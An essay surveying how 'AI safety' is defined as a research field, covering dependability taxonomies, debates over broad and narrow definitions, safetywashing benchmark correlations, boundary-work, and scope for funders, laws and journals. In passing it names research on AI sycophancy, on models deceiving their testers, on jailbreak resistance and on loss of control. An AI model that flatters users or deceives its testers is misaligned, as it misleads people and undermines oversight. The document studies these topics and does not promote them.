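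Agreement on terminology took decades. The professional society IEEE formed a committee on fault-tolerant computing in 1970. In 1980 it set up a joint committee on terminology with a working group of IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. Members presented seven position papers in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie combined the ideas in 1985. In 1992 the committee's members published a book that gave the concepts in English, French, German, Italian and Japanese. Security was the hardest part to fit in. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, gives much of the credit for including it to a series of conferences that began in 1989, where people from both specialities met. The fullest version of the concepts appeared in 2004.

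Dependability researchers realised that their subject included deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults. Security researchers, who had concentrated on keeping information secret, came to see that they also needed to keep it accurate and available. The taxonomy, which calls itself a "minimum consensus", recorded what the two groups had already started to believe.

The attempt to unify the field under "dependability" wasn't a complete success. In 2004, official standards still defined the term differently, and one focused on availability because it originated with telephone companies, which cared most about keeping lines open. Other researchers used "survivability", "trustworthiness" and "high confidence". Avižienis and his colleagues judged these "essentially equivalent" to dependability and complained that people kept presenting old ideas as new. They had also failed to agree on how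 to measure dependability. But researchers do read their taxonomy. The University of Maryland's copy of *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* alone has been downloaded 15,786 times, though downloads don't measure how many readers adopted its terms.

Parts of the taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues would suit AI quite well. In it, a service can fail either because it doesn't meet its specification or because the specification didn't describe what the system was for. The second kind of failure is close to what AI researchers call a misspecified objective. In the hospital's case, the fault would be the decision to predict cost, the error would be a low score for a very sick patient, and the failure would be that nobody offered her extra care. The taxonomy also has a class for decisions that people make deliberately, without malice, and recognise as faults only after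 something goes wrong.

The difficulty is defining "failure". Engineers can say that a drug pump has failed because everyone agrees what it is for. Whether the hospital algorithm failed depends on what the hospital wanted from it, and the taxonomy can't be used to determine what the hospital should have wanted. Failure is even harder to define for a chatbot that people use for homework, legal advice and company.

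AI safety lacks basic agreement about what a system should do. CASMI's *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, the report of a 2023 workshop of safety engineers, AI researchers and lawyers, calls defining a "safe" AI system the first obstacle to establishing the field. *The AI Risk and Safety Landscape*, by Koch, Paaßen and Herbert, reports that scientists broadly agree that AI should be safe but disagree to a surprising extent about which risks are likely and which remedies look promising. Dependability researchers could leave such questions to the user by letting each specification state how many failures were acceptable. In AI, people disagree about who the user is and whether others affected by the system should have a say.

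The computer engineers also had two established organisations to run their joint committee, and some of the same people, including Laprie and Avižienis, continued the work for more than 20 years. The AI workshops relied on volunteers from many organisations, and IASEAI has existed for only two years. The choice of words also mattered less to the engineers. Avižienis and colleagues wrote that they cared about words only as clear labels for concepts. In AI, a label can determine whether a project qualifies for a grant, and people in both camps have spent years defending their own labels.

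Finally, the engineers' subject changed slowly enough for the concepts to last. The 2004 taxonomy built directly on Laprie's 1985 paper. The Singapore group, by contrast, added a fourth area to its agenda after one year, because incidents involving AI had shown that preventing harm wasn't enough.

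## Should there be one field with one name?

The people behind the workshops and agendas mostly assumed that these fields belong together. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini have argued at length that they do. Other researchers think that a broad field makes the word "safety" easier to abuse, or that several groups that disagree will learn more than a single group that agrees.

### The argument for a broad field

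Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and call this definition the Safety Conception. It covers work on biased hiring software, loss of privacy and human extinction. It leaves out some of AI ethics, because not every moral question about AI concerns preventing harm. For example, it excludes a political philosopher's work on what gives a company the right to decide what billions of people read, and the design of AI to give citizens a new form of political representation.

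Their method is conceptual engineering, in which philosophers ask what a word ought to mean, given what people need it for. They first distinguish a group's manifest concept, which is the one people think they are using, from its operative concept, which is the one that explains how they apply the word in practice. If a club says it welcomes all musicians but admits only violinists, its manifest concept of a musician is broad and its operative concept is narrow.

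Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a similar gap in AI safety. They quote Wikipedia's article, which defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, and described it as particularly concerned with existential risk. They also quote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which defined ML safety as research to make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". These examples come from prominent people and websites, so they show that the gap exists but not how many researchers share the narrow concept.

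Among the conference papers that Silva and Oduro counted, only 11.3% of those on safety mention any harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 77.8% of those on ethics. Few of the safety papers discuss catastrophe either, so most of this research seems to be about how models behave rather than any particular kind of harm. Some of the difference arises because Silva and Oduro classified most research on social bias as ethics and did not count general mentions of "harmful content".

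Harding and Kirk-Giannini say a definition of the field should both explain why the research everyone already calls AI safety belongs together and help reduce harm from AI. They compare the Safety Conception with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, and the Engineering Conception limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

The Safety Conception serves the first purpose well. Much of the field's standard work, such as experiments on how attackers fool a model, concerns existing systems and would be useful to someone who had never thought about extinction. A language model writes both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained both. The Engineering Conception would leave out Bostrom's argument that capable machines might seek power, because that argument needs no engineering.

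For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some good projects in advance.

The comparison's setup nearly guarantees that conclusion, because if every community picks the best projects available to it, a longer list can't make the result worse. But real funders have few reviewers who could compare an audit of hiring software with a theorem about deception, and specialists may be better at spotting good work in their own area. Nobody has measured whether a real community with a broad definition prevents more harm than one with a narrow definition.

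The definition also depends on what researchers say they are trying to do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run almost the same experiment and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research. The Safety Conception has a milder form of this weakness, since nearly anyone who makes a model more accurate can say its mistakes will hurt fewer people.

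### What safety researchers had published by 2023

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue for a broad field, but they base their argument on a review of published papers. They don't want less work on extinction, but they worry that treating AI safety as a project to prevent extinction may exclude researchers with other motives and mislead the public about what the field does. They also worry that it may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

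They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy". The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added 117. They dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

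The most common risk, covered in 110 papers, was noisy or unusual data, as when a classifier fails because someone mislabelled its training examples. The difficulty of monitoring a model came up in 72 papers, badly specified systems in 66, and control, including agents whose goals don't match people's preferences, in 57. Only 20 fell under "undesirable behaviour", the group that includes arguments about superintelligence. A paper could count under several risks. Of the methods used, 201 papers tested algorithms or simulated agents, 15 were philosophical and 7 tested machines in the real world.

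A lot of published safety research has nothing to do with extinction. The review can't show how the whole field divides, because its search terms affected which papers it found. "Robust" brought in many papers on noisy data, but the search had no terms for fairness or bias. The search also missed forums and most preprints.

### When ordinary progress passes as safety

If "AI safety" covers anything that might reduce harm, a company can present ordinary product improvements as safety research. People in the field call this safetywashing. An early forum post, *beware safety washing*, predicted that it would become more prominent.

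Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Let B be the table of scores, with a row for each model and every column scaled to the same average and spread. Then:

Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

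PC₁, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. The researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings match and −100% when one reverses the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

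| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer; used to measure alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Making similar decisions about people of different ages, genders and races | 33.2% |
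| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round a model's safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

The ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four benchmarks in the table look much like additional ability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely, and a company could improve its scores on those by training a bigger model. Ren and his colleagues call this a jangle, because "safety" and "capability" had become two names for the same measurement.

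Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is an example of how this can happen unintentionally. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score. If c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of (p − c)² + p(1 − p), and lower is better. Suppose one model is 60% sure of its answers and right 60% of the time, while another is 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero for each. But the second term is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.0475 for the stronger one, so the stronger model gets a much better calibration score. Among the chatbots, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure based only on the first term had a 20.1% correlation.

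A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more truthful model may well do less harm, even if every bigger model is also more truthful. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve on its own. They would limit the term "safety research" to goals that can be measured separately from general progress, regardless of how much harm is at stake. They tested models from about 2023 and 2024, and expected that the correlations would need to be checked again as training methods changed.

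*Safetywashing* gives three reasons why people relabel ordinary research as safety: readers assume that whatever a safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and applicants want grants. A narrower name would not remove these reasons. The three bias benchmarks in the paper's main comparison had low correlations with general capabilities, although two others had high ones. Benchmarks for alignment and scalable oversight, which are central to AI safety on almost any definition, were among those with the highest correlations.

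Companies could also abuse the narrow definition in a different way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective rules. A company can weaken its safety practices without changing its definition of safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a Future of Life Institute report that found the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. Anthropic came first in the institute's ranking with a C+.

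### Which risk, and which budget?

A broad name can also hide which risk someone means. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* suggests that fear of unlikely but enormous disasters helped make "safety" the word international reports use for every kind of risk from advanced AI. Company policies use the word more narrowly. According to Silva and Oduro, most of the safety frameworks that leading developers publish set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. They name two exceptions, Cohere and NVIDIA. NVIDIA's framework sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee.

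Hospital administrators who read that a model has met its developer's safety framework could easily assume that someone had checked whether the model treats Black and white patients alike. The developer could prevent this by calling the framework a policy on weapons, hacking and loss of control.

Some people who worry about extinction fear that a broad field would spend less on preventing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a broad field can still set priorities. Work on catastrophes would come first only if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, and they suspect it wouldn't. That will alarm someone who thinks extinction is likely, which is why much of this dispute is about the size of the risk.

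The reply also assumes that funders can compare the two kinds of work. Suppose one project would almost certainly prevent 100 deaths, and another would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a million. The second project prevents 8,000 deaths on average, but if the true reduction is one in a billion, it prevents eight. Nobody can measure chances that small, so cautious reviewers might always choose the first project and enthusiastic ones the second. A funder can avoid the comparison by giving each kind of work its own budget, but that would divide the broad field again.

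### The case for several fields

In their 2026 paper on the divide between safety and ethics, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry, which a "forced synthesis" might dilute. The two groups start from different assumptions. For example, researchers who study loss of control usually assume that AI will be very capable, while some ethics researchers objected in 2022 that deployed systems often didn't work as their makers promised. AI has improved enormously since then, but a company can still sell a system that doesn't work. If everyone in a combined field accepted the same assumption, nobody would check it.

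The groups also rely on different evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 93.8% of safety papers used automated measurements, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Only 1.1% of safety papers included studies of people and 0.4% audited a system, compared with 10.5% and 4.9% of ethics papers. If the fields merged, reviewers who kept the habits of safety research might dismiss interviews with people whom a hiring program had rejected. Sharing conferences could also mean losing research on race. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that published only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

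Silva and Oduro want safety researchers to deal with racism, but they don't ask for separate fields. They argue that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. Their counts show that safety papers almost never discuss race, but can't show why. Someone could draw the same line because they think extinction would be worse than any other harm.

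The argument for several fields is strongest if researchers read one another's work, because separate groups can't otherwise correct each other's assumptions. But few papers in either field discuss the other's arguments.

### Why groups guard some names and share others

Researchers also have practical reasons to care where a field ends. Gieryn (1983) observed in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that philosophers had long tried to say what separates science from everything else, while officials and editors drew the line every day. The National Science Foundation funded some physicists but no psychics, and journals rejected manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science to win authority and money, keep both from rivals, and protect their research from political interference.

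One of his examples is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London when there were few jobs for scientists. The Church had great influence over education, and clergymen claimed that national prayers had cured the Prince of Wales of typhoid. Tyndall supported an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital, so that people could compare the hospital's death rates before and after. Engineers were rivals too, because many people credited them with building the railways without help from science. Tyndall presented science as practical and experimental when he compared it with religion, and as theoretical when he compared it with engineering.

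Some names for AI research separate one group or topic from another. Yampolskiy's "AI safety engineering" set computer scientists apart from philosophers, and "existential safety" set work on extinction apart from work on self-driving cars. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see boundary work in arguments about who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics.

Other names are useful because they include more people. *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (Rip and Voß, 2013) examines names such as "nanotechnology", which connect many kinds of research with a promise to society. For instance, ministers understand the problem of an ageing society, so scientists can ask them to support "ageing research" more easily than "biogerontology". The promise brings in money and gives new fields time to develop. In return, researchers face pressure to show that their work is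 relevant.

An umbrella term can also protect a bad idea. In the 1990s, governments and cities invested in projects for the "information superhighway". When some of these failed, officials blamed the circumstances of those projects and paid for more. Not every umbrella term becomes established. "Nanotechnology" did, but in 2013 "sustainability science", "earth system science" and "global change research" were still rival names for much the same area.

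In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect that a broader field would involve more people and could attract more funding. They give no evidence for this, though the National Science Foundation's safety programme did attract a second funder with different concerns. Both theories come from studies of other sciences, and neither can show which definition of AI safety is best, because a definition may be right even if it helps the careers of the people who propose it.

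### Shared problems without a merger

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) take a position between one field and several. They distinguish between bridging communities, bridging worldviews and bridging problems, and argue only for bridging problems. Safety and ethics researchers could then work together on a particular question while keeping their own conferences, funders and philosophies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect this to bring the communities closer eventually.

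They are careful about how much they claim. They don't say that joint work is the best response to every disagreement between the fields, or even to the main ones, and they accept that confrontation or separate work may sometimes be better. They propose five subjects for joint research, based on 163 papers that discuss the other field's positions or connect the two fields' concerns:

- what the test of an AI system can and can't establish
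- how one safeguard can weaken another, and who suffers when it does
- when developers should let anyone download a model
- the combined risks of many AI systems
- how public oversight could limit competition that makes developers careless

On the third subject, a government needs to know both how easily criminals could misuse a model that anyone can download and who would lose access if a few companies controlled all the best models.

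Only six of the papers deal with the fourth subject. If ten banks use loan software built on the same model, testing each bank's program separately might not reveal that all ten will refuse the same person. Safety researchers have studied failures that spread between systems, and ethics researchers have studied what happens to people who can't appeal an automated refusal.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol identified the themes behind this list, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't compare its coding with an independent reading. The papers show that the two fields discuss some of the same problems, but not that they would solve them faster together. The proposal also leaves out money and conflicting moral views, which may be the main causes of the fields' quarrels. But it is easier to try than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal that AI companies stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, because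 two researchers can write a paper about downloadable models without agreeing about extinction.

### A search, a grant call, a law and a journal

People use a field's name for several purposes, and the problems caused by defining the field too broadly or too narrowly depend on the purpose.

Someone searching the literature should start with a broad scope, because missing an important paper could mean repeating a year's work, while an irrelevant one wastes only a minute. The 2025 review discarded about 86% of the papers it found, and a language model can now do most of that sorting. Silva and Oduro had one model pick out anything that might be relevant, then used longer instructions to check the 8,374 papers that remained. Someone counting a field's papers instead needs a precise definition of the field.

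A funder should usually name a specific harm and let applicants choose the method. Psychologists and logicians can tell whether they have something to offer if the call is for "ways to detect that a model is deceiving its testers", whereas a call for "research on AI safety" encourages applicants to relabel work they would have done anyway. The funder could also ask how a project would improve safety beyond what more capable models would bring anyway, which is the test Ren and his colleagues recommend for benchmarks. A broad name is still useful to an official who has to persuade a ministry to pay for several such calls.

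A law needs the most exact scope because companies have to know what they must do. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, defines safety broadly as the absence of harm to people or the environment, but adds that each sector needs its own thresholds for acceptable risk. Without those thresholds, a law based on that definition could forbid almost any mistake. A narrow law would leave gaps. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that the frameworks for the most advanced models, and the laws based on them, are closer to security than safety because they cover the model and not the people around it. Such a law would not cover the hospital algorithm. Legislators could address it through discrimination or medical law, as long as they don't assume an "AI safety" law already covers it.

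A journal's scope should depend on what its reviewers can judge. A journal about every harm from AI might need experts on neural networks, employment law and moral philosophy for a single issue, and the Alignment Journal has had trouble finding reviewers for a much narrower range. A conference can be broader, because it can give each kind of paper its own reviewers and still bring the authors together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could then have the shared venues they want without people who build benchmarks having to judge interview studies.
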